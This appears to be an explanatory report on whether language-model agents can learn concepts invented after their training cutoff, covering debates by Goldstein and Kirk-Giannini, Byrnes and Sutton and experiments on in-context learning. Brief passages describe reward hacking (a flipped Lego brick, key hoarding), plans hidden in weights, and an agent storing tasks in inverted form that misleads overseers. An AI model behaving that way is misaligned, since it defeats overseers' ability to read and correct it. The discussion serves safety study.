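# Can language-model agents keep pace with concepts humans have not yet invented?

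## The question and the ideas it needs

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly to plan and act towards a goal, usually with tools and a stored memory. People use such agents to write software, search the scientific literature and run experiments. Most of an agent's concepts come from its language model's training text, which people wrote before some cutoff date. Often only facts change after that date, such as the name of a prime minister or the price of a chip. But sometimes people need a new concept to understand what is happening. It then matters whether agents can acquire the concept too, or must wait until people have thought of it, written about it and trained a new model on the writing.

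### The 2023 exchange

The question in this form comes from a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In 2023 the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that language-model agents, which they call "language agents", are easier to keep under control than other kinds of AI.

Their argument starts from the usual way of training an AI system. Developers write a mathematical function that scores the system's behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to raise the score. Sometimes the score doesn't match the goal. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and the agent learned to flip the brick over. Even when the score is right, the system can learn a different goal that happened to go along with the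 intended one in training. Agents that learned to open chests with keys, in a setting with many chests and few keys, went on collecting keys when keys were plentiful and chests were scarce. When a trained network does something odd, people can learn little about why by looking inside it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the user of a language agent can write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and leave the rest to the model's common sense. The agent keeps its beliefs, desires, plans and observations as English sentences in files, so a person can open the files and see what it is trying to do. In the journal version, they add that these sentences only need to play the role of beliefs and desires, and that no part of their argument depends on the agent having a real mind.

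Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimate how much language agents would reduce the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They start from Joe Carlsmith's analysis, which breaks that risk into a chain of propositions and gives each a probability conditional on the ones before. The last four are that safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI of similar ability (0.4), that some systems will meet inputs that set off power-seeking (0.65), that the power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers humanity (0.4), and that this would be an existential catastrophe (0.95). These multiply to about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents should lower the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second "moderately". If "very substantially" means dividing by ten and "moderately" means dividing by two,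 the total falls 200-fold, to about 0.05%. If they mean cuts of 50% and 25%, it falls about fivefold, to 1.9%. Their own summary, "approximately one order of magnitude", lies between. The calculation is best taken as an illustration. It also covers only catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system, a limit that Kirk-Giannini stressed when a critic, Yum, argued in 2024 that obedient agents would be more useful to malicious users.

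Two steps in this argument matter for new concepts. First, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that a goal in plain language keeps its meaning in unfamiliar situations, because the model can use common sense to work out what the goal requires there. The model learned that common sense from its training text. Second, ordinary use leaves the model itself unchanged. They reason that an unchanging model cannot build up a secret plan over time, since the plan would have to sit in the agent's memory files, where people could read it. They even suggest that the safest path may be to improve an agent's memory and tools and leave the underlying model more or less as it is, but this would also leave the model with the concepts it started with.

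A commenter on the forum asked what happens as the world changes and the model meets situations less and less like its training data, for example because it lacks a concept that is important for reasoning about the new world. The commenter asked whether we wait for humans to invent the concept and use it long enough to produce a body of new text, then update the model, and tentatively suggested that this might be "too slow/uncompetitive".

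The authors replied that updating the model to include new concepts would not be uncompetitive, because people invent new concepts slowly. They considered new knowledge about the world a harder issue, but thought browser plugins could perhaps supply it.

Whether concepts really arrive slowly is an empirical question that is far from settled. As for the other half of the reply, search tools are now a standard part of agents, so an agent that lacks a recent fact can often look it up. Facts now look like the easier of the two problems, at least where someone has written them down.

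### How an agent works

To see where a new concept could enter an agent, it helps to take the machine apart. The description in Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, is useful because it is so deflationary. A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. If $z$ is the prompt and $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the tokens that follow it, the probability of the whole continuation is

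$$p_\theta(x \mid z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)$$

where $x_{<t}$ means all the tokens before the $t$-th. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers inside the model. Training sets the weights so that text which people really wrote comes out as probable. A shorter second stage then nudges them towards answers that people rate highly or that pass some test of correctness. The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the training data.

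After training, ordinary use does not change the weights $\theta$. Only the text the model reads, $z$ and $x_{<t}$, varies from one use to the next, and it has to fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. So a concept can reach the model's output only if training put it into the weights or if it is present in the window, either because someone wrote it there or because the model has just worked it out. In-context learning is when a model adapts to text in the window without any change to its weights. The adaptation lasts as long as that text stays in the window.

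An agent runs this same prediction step in a loop. At each turn, a program builds the model's input from the user's request, the latest observation from the environment and a summary of earlier steps. The model usually outputs some reasoning about what to do and then an action, often code that calls a tool such as a search engine. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Franceschelli and Musolesi put "reasoning" in quotation marks because the model produces it the same way as everything else, by predicting what is likely to come next.

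That written reasoning is usually called chain of thought. It often improves the answers, and people can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper that Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed, calls this a unique opportunity for safety because systems that think and act through human language may be easier to understand than other kinds of AI. This hope is close to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's, and it depends on the text staying readable.

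Since the context window is limited and empties between tasks, most agents also have an external memory, made up of notes, skills or documents that the agent saves outside the model and reads back later. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is a simulated town called Smallville, which Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is an agent with a short written backstory and a growing list of observations in plain English. The list soon gets too long to use in full, so the program has the language model score each memory for importance and pick out the ones relevant to the current situation. From time to time, the program asks the model for generalizations about the resident's values and relationships, and adds these "reflections" to the list. In the simulation, a resident named Sam Moore woke up with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening the whole town was discussing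 his chances.

Reflection is the obvious place for a new concept to appear in an agent like this, and the concept would be stored as a sentence in a file. The model's weights would not change, so the model would have to work out the concept again from that note each time the note returned to its context window.

For programming languages, there is an informal answer to how much worse that is than having the idea in the weights. Ronacher (2026), in *A Language For Agents*, asks whether an agent does dramatically better in a programming language that is in its weights, and answers "Obviously yes". This is one developer's experience, not a measurement. Ronacher nonetheless expects agents to bring about more new programming languages, but earlier thought the mass of existing code would lock in the old ones.

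### New facts and new concepts

In this report, a concept is a reusable way of grouping and explaining things that lets its user draw conclusions that a list of facts would not. A new fact usually fits into concepts the reader already has. For example, anyone who knows what a prime minister is can learn the name of the new one from a single line of text. A new concept changes which facts belong together and which are worth looking for.

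Suppose a reader has every medical text written up to about 1850, before germ theory, and nothing later. They include a report that in 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician at Vienna's general hospital, had doctors wash their hands in chlorinated lime between dissecting corpses and examining women in labour, and that deaths from childbed fever then fell sharply. Semmelweis blamed the deaths on decaying matter that doctors had carried from the corpses on their hands.

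With ten thousand more case records from the same sort of ward, this reader could say more exactly how many lives the washing saves, and perhaps that a long wash beats a short one. But the records would not help much with situations they do not contain, such as whether a quick rinse is enough if the hands no longer smell, whether it matters if all the doctors dry their hands on one towel, or whether boiling water would do as well as chlorinated lime for the instruments.

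If the reader is instead given the concept of a germ, the answers follow without any new cases. A germ is a living thing too small to see. It passes from body to body, multiplies where it settles, makes people ill, and dies in boiling water or certain chemicals. A quick rinse is risky because the few germs left behind can multiply, whereas a trace of decaying matter would only get weaker as it spread. The shared towel may undo the washing. Boiling should work, even though it involves no chlorine. A midwife who has never been near a corpse should still wash between patients, because a living patient can be the source. The reader would also start to look at infected wounds and bad wells, which the old books treat as separate subjects.

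Someone with no concept of a germ could have established each of these points by trial, but they would have had no particular reason to test the towel rather than the wallpaper. A concept can also mislead, so the conclusions it suggests still need checking. For example, someone who has just learned germ theory might well look for a germ that causes scurvy, which is caused by a lack of vitamin C.

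There is no sharp line between facts and concepts. "Germs cause childbed fever" is a fact to anyone who knows what a germ is, and a search engine can find it in a second. The same sentence would be of little use to a reader in 1850 until someone explained what germs are.

### Three abilities

We might ask three things of this reader, or of an agent in the same position, and people who argue about whether AI can handle new concepts often have different ones in mind.

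The least demanding way to keep pace is to take up a concept that people coined after the training cutoff. For example, someone gives the reader a textbook page from 1890 that explains germs, then asks about the towel, which the page does not mention. A right answer suggests that the reader can use the concept, not just repeat its definition.

Forming a concept from examples is harder. The reader gets no explanation, only cases from wards, wells and wounds with a note of whether illness spread in each, and has to find what the cases where it spread have in common. The reader still gets some help, because somebody chose those cases and put them side by side, and that person very likely had the concept already.

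When a concept has not been invented, nobody has laid out the cases and nobody can mark the answer. Whoever invents it has to notice that the accepted explanation is failing, think of another, and find a way to test it. An agent's success with the textbook page is weak evidence that it can do this, because the page already contains the part of the work that took medicine so long.

It also matters whether a concept is new to a model or new to people. Germ theory is new to a model if its training data leave it out, even though doctors already know it. A concept is new to people only if no one has formed it yet. An experimenter can arrange for a concept to be new to a model and grade the result against the known answer. The forum commenter was worried about concepts that are new to people, which can be tested only by how well they work.

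Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity that help describe how new an idea is. As Franceschelli and Musolesi explain them, combinational creativity means combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity means searching for new ideas within a conceptual space, the system of rules and assumptions that determines what is possible in a field. Transformational creativity means changing that space so that people can think previously inconceivable things. In the medicine of 1850, bringing a bleaching agent into the maternity ward was combinational. Most doctors believed that bad air caused disease, so devising a better ventilation scheme would have been exploratory. Germ theory was transformational because it changed the space, making it possible to understand, for instance, how a healthy person could spread a deadly disease.

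The boundaries between combination, exploration and transformation are not sharp. People had seen tiny organisms through microscopes since the 17th century, and the idea that disease passes from person to person is older still, so germ theory can be described as a combination too. Franceschelli and Musolesi hold that today's agents can combine and explore but do not transform, but they concede that how to test for transformation is an open and "potentially unsolvable" problem. Saying that an AI system has "merely recombined" known ideas therefore does not settle much. It is more informative to ask what people can now work out that they could not before.

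### Waiting, or letting agents make their own

The commenter's worry comes down to a choice about where an agent's new concepts should come from.

New concepts could continue to come from people. Somebody has an idea, others adopt it and write about it, and developers train the next model on what they wrote. This is slow, but by the time the concept reaches an agent, people already understand it and can tell when the agent is misusing it. If agents are good at learning concepts from a prompt, one clear page might replace a whole literature and a new round of training. That would make the wait much shorter, though somebody would still have to have the idea and write the page.

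Or agents could form concepts themselves and keep them, either as notes in external memory or in the weights, through training on self-generated data. In a survey of agents built on language models, Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues present something like this as the answer to the shortage of training text, because models could keep learning from what agents do while they work, without ever larger datasets. Agents would then not need a person to form a concept first. But if the weights change as the agent works, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lose one of their reasons for thinking that a plan could not be hidden in the weights. If the concepts are kept in memory files instead, people can still open the files but may not understand the concepts in them.

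Another commenter in 2023 raised a related point by imagining an agent that stores every task as its opposite and flips it back on reading. The agent's file is in good English, but anyone who reads it literally will misunderstand it. The authors answered that the stored words need not have their ordinary meanings, as long as people who know how the agent is built can work out a translation. The flipped tasks are easy to translate because people understand both the sentence and its opposite. But a concept that no person has yet formed has no ready equivalent in human language, so somebody would have to learn it before they could translate it.

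## Arguments about what a text-trained model could learn or invent

Agents can form and keep their own concepts only if their underlying language models can. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies how brains learn, argued in 2026 that a model with fixed weights cannot keep building new concepts on earlier ones for long. No set of notes would spare a 15-year-old the 20 years of work it takes to become a leading expert, and in Byrnes's view no context window could turn GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, into GPT-5. He was answering people who treat continual learning, which means gaining knowledge and skills through long experience without losing earlier ones, as a problem of keeping track of information. If that were the whole problem, a longer context window or better notes would solve it.

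### Imitating a learner

Byrnes's examples of continual learning are the human brain and two game-playing programs, the deep Q-network of 2013 and AlphaZero of 2017. Both programs start from random weights and learn to play very well with no expert to copy.

The deep Q-network learned Atari video games such as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The network, written $Q_w$, estimates how many points each move will eventually bring. Suppose it makes move $a$ in situation $s$, scores $r$ points and ends up in situation $s'$. It can then compare its old estimate with one that takes account of what just happened, and change its weights $w$ to shrink the difference. Leaving out some engineering details, each step is

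$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_w(s', a') - Q_w(s, a), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_w Q_w(s, a)$$

where $\gamma$ makes distant points count for a little less than immediate ones and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. One step hardly alters how the network plays. The skill comes from millions of steps, each of which starts from the weights that the last one left behind.

Now suppose a transformer, the kind of network inside most language models, trains on a record of the Q-network's moves over a million iterations, as its play goes from random to competent. The transformer learns to predict each move from the ones before, as a language model learns to predict the next token. The experimenters then freeze its weights and let it play the moves it predicts. Byrnes thinks it would not keep improving over the next ten million moves until it played far better than the Q-network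 ever did in the record, even if all ten million moves fitted into its context window.

A real Q-network would keep changing its weights throughout those ten million moves, but the transformer can't change its own. It would have to use its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads, to work out what the Q-network's weights would have become and what a network with those weights would do next. The transformer may well have learned how to play Breakout, along with the Q-network's early mistakes, but continuing the Q-network's learning is a different ability.

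Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator would have that ability. Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method of prediction that considers every possible computer program and favours short ones. It gives a sequence $x$ the probability

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U(p)$ is the output of program $p$ and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. Given enough of the Atari record, this method would settle on the Q-network's own program, update rule included, and could predict its play indefinitely. But no real computer can carry it out. Training a transformer searches only among the things that a transformer can compute in a forward pass, meaning one run through the network from input to prediction. The search ends at whichever of these comes closest to the Q-network, and Byrnes sees no reason to expect a complete learning algorithm of a different design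 to be among them.

Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out where a large learning algorithm gets to after millions of steps is to run the steps, which means using the algorithm rather than imitating it. Byrnes applies the same argument to human learning. A language model can imitate Joe well as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. But Byrnes doubts that it can imitate Joe's learning during that month well enough to simulate a person spending years building a field that is not in the training data.

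Byrnes warns readers not to conclude that language models are dumb or that they could never scale to superintelligence. The argument also doesn't rule out a continual-learning system that includes a language model, as long as something changes the weights. A critic asked why Byrnes focused on imitation when developers also train the leading models by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. Byrnes admitted to having been a bit sloppy and broadened the claim to say that no kind of training, including reinforcement learning, can teach a model to do open-ended learning with its weights fixed. The broader claim is the relevant one for agents, because their models have usually had both kinds of training.

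### An unread textbook and a sealed datacenter

Two thought experiments extend the argument to new concepts. In one, a model's context window contains a giant textbook of an unknown science that is wildly different from anything in the training data. Byrnes says the model would "absolutely not" be able to understand the field, criticize it and build on it.

The other starts from a description of future AI by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If human geniuses lived in a virtual world inside a sealed datacenter for the equivalent of 100 years, whoever opened it would find new sciences and schools of philosophy. To do the same, language models with fixed weights would have to store that century of work in their context windows and keep adding to it. They couldn't do this if they can't build on even one unfamiliar textbook.

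The textbook experiment is feasible, unlike the datacenter experiment, and Byrnes has described a version of it. Developers would train a model on text with no trace of linear algebra or anything that grew out of it, put linear algebra textbooks in its context window, and ask it hard questions that the books do not answer. As far as Byrnes knew, no one had tried this. A good version would also train a second, otherwise identical model on the same text plus the textbooks. If only the second model did well, the difference would come from having the concepts in the weights rather than in the context window. If both failed, the textbooks may have been too little to learn from.

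It is not obvious what to delete, though. Another sceptic proposed the same test with angular momentum, the physical quantity that keeps a spinning top upright, and later called the example confused. Textbooks now define angular momentum with an operation called the cross product, but physicists had worked out a great deal about it before anyone set out the cross product explicitly. Deleting the cross product as well might make the test unfairly hard, but leaving it in might give away much of the answer. By the time the sceptic called the example confused, they would also no longer have been very surprised if a near-future reasoning model passed.

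Byrnes offers indirect evidence for the view that models need their concepts in the weights. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, people doing very original work complain that models slide back to familiar ideas, and models do worse in large private codebases whose peculiarities appear nowhere on the internet. These observations also fit the milder view that models can learn concepts from the context window, but less reliably. The spending on data might only mean that training is the cheapest way to teach a model something that millions of people will ask about. Experiments that measure learning from the prompt are better evidence than these observations.

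### How far the context window can stand in for weights

Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that a transformer can have the effect of a weight update without changing any weights. Suppose the window contains example pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$ and the task is to predict the $y$ that goes with a new $x$. One way is to fit a matrix $W$ so that $Wx_i$ comes close to $y_i$. Starting from $W = 0$, a single step of gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, gives $W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The prediction is then

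$$\hat{y} = Wx = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x)$$

The expression on the right no longer contains $W$. It adds up the known answers, giving more weight to those whose $x_i$ resembles the new $x$. Transformers combine information from different parts of a text through an operation called attention, and a simplified form of attention computes this kind of sum. One layer can therefore imitate one update, and a stack of layers can imitate several.

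Byrnes accepts this result but thinks it covers only a short stretch of learning. Future models might match what sealed-in human geniuses could do in a minute, because people form few new concepts in that time. As one commenter pointed out, a transformer with $D$ layers can imitate only about $D$ successive updates, however long its context window. Large language models have on the order of a hundred layers, but the Atari program needs millions of updates.

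The obvious reply is that a model doesn't have to do everything in one forward pass. It can write down an intermediate conclusion, read it back and continue from there. A model with $D$ layers that writes $T$ tokens gets roughly $T \times D$ layers of computation in a row. A critic of Byrnes argued that a model could work out what a matrix is this way, write itself a good explanation, and then use it to start on eigenvectors, a harder idea that depends on matrices. Reinforcement learning could reward the model for writing explanations it can easily use.

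Byrnes does not think the written notes help. Most sentences in a linear algebra textbook connect one unfamiliar concept to another, so a reader who knows neither can't understand them. A person who studies for weeks slowly starts to understand the book because their brain changes. A model with fixed weights comes to the book "with fresh eyes" for every token it writes. Its notes only add more explanations to a textbook that already had good ones.

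The dispute is partly about how transformers work. The early layers process each new token first, and they cannot access what the later layers computed for previous tokens. The later layers' conclusions return to the early layers only through the written token, and one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. But the model can write thousands of tokens, and each later pass has to take only a small further step. Byrnes's argument requires that no possible text could explain eigenvectors well enough for a model new to them to take the next step, which is a strong claim to make without an experiment. Byrnes accepts that a model could in principle compute anything with the help of its notes, much as a clerk can follow a program's instructions by hand without knowing what the program is for, but sees no realistic route from there to understanding. The critic agreed that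 models at the time were bad at this kind of learning.

Byrnes also compares the model to a relay of capable adults from before linear algebra existed, each of whom works for one hour and leaves notes for the next. Byrnes thinks they would never invent linear algebra, because a newcomer would need more than an hour to absorb what the others have done. This seems right for people, but a language model reads far faster, so it is not clear what an hour of human work corresponds to for the model.

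### Training on records of learning

In 2022, Laskin and colleagues tried something close to the Atari thought experiment, using a method they called algorithm distillation. They recorded reinforcement-learning agents improving at many small tasks and trained a transformer to predict the agents' next actions from long stretches of these recordings. The transformer's scores on new tasks rose as it played, even though its weights were fixed. Laskin and colleagues concluded that it had learned a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

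Byrnes replies that the new tasks were too simple and too much like the old ones. In one, an agent had to find an invisible goal square in a small room. A transformer could do well by learning a habit from the records, such as wandering until it gets a reward and then returning to the same square. Its score would rise from one attempt to the next, but it could not discover a strategy the recorded agents had never used.

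A critic pointed to a graph in a later paper, *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*. It shows the imitator improving quickly over 31 rounds of play while the program it learned from hardly improves. Byrnes suspected that the imitator had trained on a much longer record, in which the other program did eventually get good. The critic agreed and withdrew the point, but still maintained that such systems can adapt to quite different tasks. Byrnes argues that the imitator has not learned how to learn, and compares it to someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat a video-game opponent and then, having learned how to beat that opponent, does it in two.

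Researchers could test this disagreement by cutting off the record long before the original program reaches its best play, training the imitator on what is left, and checking whether it goes on to beat everything in its training data. Byrnes found no such result in the three papers of this kind that he had read. In the same discussion, another critic reported a very small positive result. A network trained on histories of 50 choices between slot machines, made by a standard rule, kept choosing sensibly up to the 100th choice. That rule only has to keep a count and an average for each machine, so the result is weak evidence about an algorithm that adjusts millions of weights.

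### Letting experience change the weights

If fixed weights are the obstacle, developers could update them with an outer loop that collects what an agent works out in its context window, selects the best of it and trains the model on that. Byrnes counts this as true continual learning, so the argument about imitation does not apply to it. It would take experiments to find out whether such methods can add knowledge without damaging old abilities.

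One critic long argued that learning within the context window would never be enough, but now leans towards thinking that small changes will be enough, such as occasionally training a model further on its own reasoning. The old view had made this critic's predictions about AI worse, which is evidence against Byrnes's position, though only informal evidence.

Byrnes separately argues that a closed system of language models, running without people, cannot come up with useful new concepts and get them into its own weights. Most half-formed ideas are bad, so something has to select which ones to train on. If the model makes that choice itself, its mistakes go into the next version, which then selects from the next batch of ideas, and the errors pile up.

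Another participant responded by citing an AI system that had just succeeded in mathematics by a process that looked rather like human mathematical progress. Byrnes pointed out that this system used Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, whereas people did mathematics for thousands of years without such help. Byrnes then left the argument, saying "Time will tell!" The Lean example shows that a loop can avoid piling up errors when it has an outside check, meaning a test whose result does not depend on the model's own judgment. But a proof checker tests only whether a proof is valid, and a valid proof can contain a useless definition. To test Byrnes's claim, researchers would have to run a loop for many rounds without people or a proof checker, and see whether later models could use concepts coined by earlier ones to solve new kinds of problems.

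### The case for learning from experience

The best-known case for changing the data is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* by David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025). Silver led the work on AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They predict that new agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience. They suggest that an agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved from one explanation to the other by making hypotheses and testing them against the world, and agents would have to do the same. In a passage that Crouse (2025) quotes in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, Silver and Sutton write that what AI can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science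 is "rapidly approaching a limit".

Sutton has since put this more strongly in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He described the training of a language model as a process that generates and organizes new concepts, and objected that developers let it happen "just once", after which "the weights never change". He finds it strange that anyone expects expert-level work from a system that has stopped learning. In July 2026, Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company to build AI that learns in real time at Oak Lab, a company he co-founded (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

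Both founders also reject synthetic data, by which they mean datasets and simulations that people design. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so a simulation always leaves out things that turn out to matter. Javed asked who would produce the data if the engineers at the big AI companies all went on holiday. To teach a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, those companies would first have to hire people who understood how to do it. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers keep correcting those simulations against the real world, and that an agent should build and correct its own.

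Sutton and Javed agree with Byrnes that the weights have to keep changing, but they do not share his pessimism about machines that learn without people. They say an agent that acts in the world gets its corrections from the world. In an interview published in 金 (2026), *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, Sutton suggested how such an agent might choose what to learn. A baby plays with a toy until it stops learning from it, then gets bored and moves on, and an agent could likewise treat its own rate of learning as a reward. This reward would give the agent a reason to explore, but it would not show which of the agent's conclusions are true.

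Javed concedes that today's systems entirely lack the ability to form new abstractions and plan with them, which is close to what Byrnes says about language models. Sutton proposes an architecture called OaK, short for "Options and Knowledge", to remedy this. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) describes an agent that sets its own subproblems. It picks out features of its situation that matter, learns a skill for bringing each one about, and plans in terms of those skills. Sutton concedes that nobody can build it yet, and said that artificial general intelligence may be 5, 10 or even 20 years away. Javed also said that developers could not simply add continual learning to an existing model, and would have to train a new one from scratch with algorithms that learn how to learn. Sutton was raising money for Oak Lab at the time, so he had a commercial interest in persuading people that the current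 approach has reached its limits.

*强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026) reports that Sutton said at a conference that month that learning from human data has already reached its limit, because the good sources are used up and the method cannot generate new knowledge. Progress since 2025 doesn't settle whether this is true, because developers now train models on human text and then by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and either could explain why a new model does better. A more informative test would train two models on the same human data, one by imitation alone and the other with a long period of trial and error as well, then compare them on problems that nobody had solved when the data was collected.

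### Whether existing concepts are enough

The claim that models cannot generate new knowledge is too strong. The blogger Masley asked the language model Claude how many restaurant avocado toasts would cost as much as renovating Washington's Union Station. Probably no one had known the answer, about half a billion, though two web searches would have been enough to find it. Masley suggests that people who say AI can't create new knowledge usually mean new concepts. Masley also doubts that current models can create those, and finds it hard to imagine one inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training text had hinted at them. A reader replied that people did not invent negative numbers all at once either, but developed the idea gradually over a long time.

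AI systems might become extremely powerful by acquiring new knowledge, without any update to their concepts. One participant in these debates used to think that the inability to absorb new concepts quickly was a big obstacle to very powerful AI, but changed their mind. Important new concepts are rare and spread slowly, so a system that skilfully used the ones in its training text might still far surpass people in strategy and improve its own design. If it did eventually need new concepts, it could get them clumsily, by trying candidates out in simulations, checking the simulations against reality and training itself on the results. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini took comfort from the slow arrival of new concepts, but here it supports the more worrying conclusion that AI systems may not need them.

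Byrnes's main opponent argued more narrowly that AI research already has well-developed concepts from computer science, statistics and machine learning, and that a lot of useful work remains that needs few new ones. Results in mathematics were consistent with this. In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, Schneier (2026) sorted AI's results up to that point in 2026 into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

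Byrnes agrees with much of this. Models have read so much that they can do a great deal using only the concepts they were trained on. One critic worried that ten years ago the same argument would have ruled out AI doing eight hours of an expert programmer's work, which involves navigating unfamiliar code. Byrnes answered that a person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take a century of reading day and night, could do such tasks without learning anything new.

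That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because whenever a model succeeds, Byrnes can say it must already have had the concepts. The linear algebra experiment avoids this problem, since the experimenters decide beforehand which concepts the model lacks.

How often valuable work requires a new concept is a separate empirical question that no experiment on a model can answer. Researchers would have to study past advances in some field and ask how far people could have got with the concepts they already had. Semmelweis, for example, saved lives through handwashing without having the concept of a germ.

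## Experiments on learning a new concept from the prompt

Few researchers have tried anything as costly as the linear algebra experiment Byrnes described. Most put something unfamiliar in an existing model's context window and test what the model can do with it.

In 2020, GPT-3's developers told the model, an early large language model, that to "farduddle" is to jump up and down very fast, and asked for a sentence that used the word. GPT-3 wrote a sensible one about a child getting excited during a game of tag. This was a very easy test because GPT-3 already knew about jumping and speed, so it only had to attach a new word to a combination of familiar ideas. Finding the combination from examples is harder, and harder still if the parts are unfamiliar too.

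### Weighing hypotheses

In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is a kind of Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical method for updating beliefs on evidence. A news story and a recipe continue differently, so a model that predicts text well has to infer from the opening lines which sort of text it is reading. Xie and colleagues suggest that it treats examples in a prompt the same way. It behaves as if it held many hypotheses about the rule behind the examples and averaged their predictions, giving more say to those that fit:

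$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_h p(y \mid x, h)\, p(h \mid D), \qquad p(h \mid D) \propto p(h) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, h)$$

Here $D$ is the set of $n$ examples, $x$ is the new case, and $p(h)$ is the prior, the probability of hypothesis $h$ before any examples. Training puts the prior into the weights and the user puts the examples into the context window, so the formula doesn't require the weights to change.

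Suppose a prompt lists objects and marks some of them with a made-up word. An odd rule, such as "blue or hollow but not both", has a prior of 0.001. Its only rival, with a prior of 0.999, is that the labels are random, which gives each label a probability of one half. If every example fits the odd rule, then after $n$ examples its probability is

$$p(\text{rule} \mid D) = \frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 2^{-n}}$$

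Each example doubles the odds, so a rule that starts out a thousand times less likely than its rival needs only about ten examples to catch up. Its probability is 0.03 after 5 examples, 0.51 after 10 and 0.999 after 20. But a rule with a prior of zero stays at zero however many examples fit it.

On this account, a model can learn a new concept from examples only if its prior for that concept is above zero. A model that can combine familiar parts assigns a tiny probability to each of an enormous number of rules it has never encountered, probably including "blue or hollow but not both". If a concept can't be built from the parts the model has, examples won't help. The formula doesn't specify which concepts those are for any real model.

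Researchers disagree about whether real models work this way. In 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the labels in prompt examples with random ones and found that models classified new cases almost as well as with the correct labels. This suggests that the models mostly used the examples to identify which familiar task the user wanted, which fits the Bayesian account. But in 2023, Wei and colleagues found that large models also follow systematically flipped labels, calling positive film reviews negative, so they can learn something from the examples that contradicts their training.

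In 2024, Falck, Wang and Holmes more directly challenged the claim that in-context learning is Bayesian. If a Bayesian reasoner makes up further examples and reads them back, its forecasts should on average stay the same, because it can't learn anything from its own guesses. Falck and colleagues found that the forecasts of several language models drifted, and that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more examples as a Bayesian reasoner's would. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. One could still argue that it is approximately Bayesian, but that is much harder to test.

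### Variety in training

Raventós and colleagues tested the zero-prior case in 2023 with small transformers. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs $(x_k, y_k)$, where $x_k$ was a list of eight numbers and $y_k = w \cdot x_k$ plus noise. The coefficients $w$ came from a fixed collection $w_1, \dots, w_M$, and each entry counted as one task. The researchers then tested the transformers on coefficients outside the collection.

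A Bayesian reasoner who knew how the training data were made would give any other coefficients a prior of zero. Its estimate would always be a blend of the $M$ sets it knew,

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-S_j / 2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-S_j / 2\sigma^2}}, \qquad S_j = \sum_k (y_k - w_j \cdot x_k)^2$$

where $S_j$ measures how badly task $j$ fits the examples and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. With few training tasks, the transformers behaved like this and did badly on new coefficients. Once the number of tasks rose past a threshold, somewhere above ten thousand in the main experiment, they behaved more like ridge regression, a standard statistical method that can arrive at any coefficients at all:

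$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here $X$ is the table of inputs and $y$ is the list of answers. The transformers now did well on tasks they had never seen. Raventós and colleagues called this non-Bayesian, because the blend would have done better on the tasks the transformers were trained on.

The Bayesian account can still hold if we assume that the transformer has a broader prior of its own. But then a concept's absence from the training data does not show that its prior is zero. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that models can learn new concepts, although every unseen task in the experiment was still a linear function of eight numbers. Training on a variety of tasks taught the transformers to learn any function in this family, but the experiment did not test whether they could learn functions outside it.

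### Familiar words on a new map

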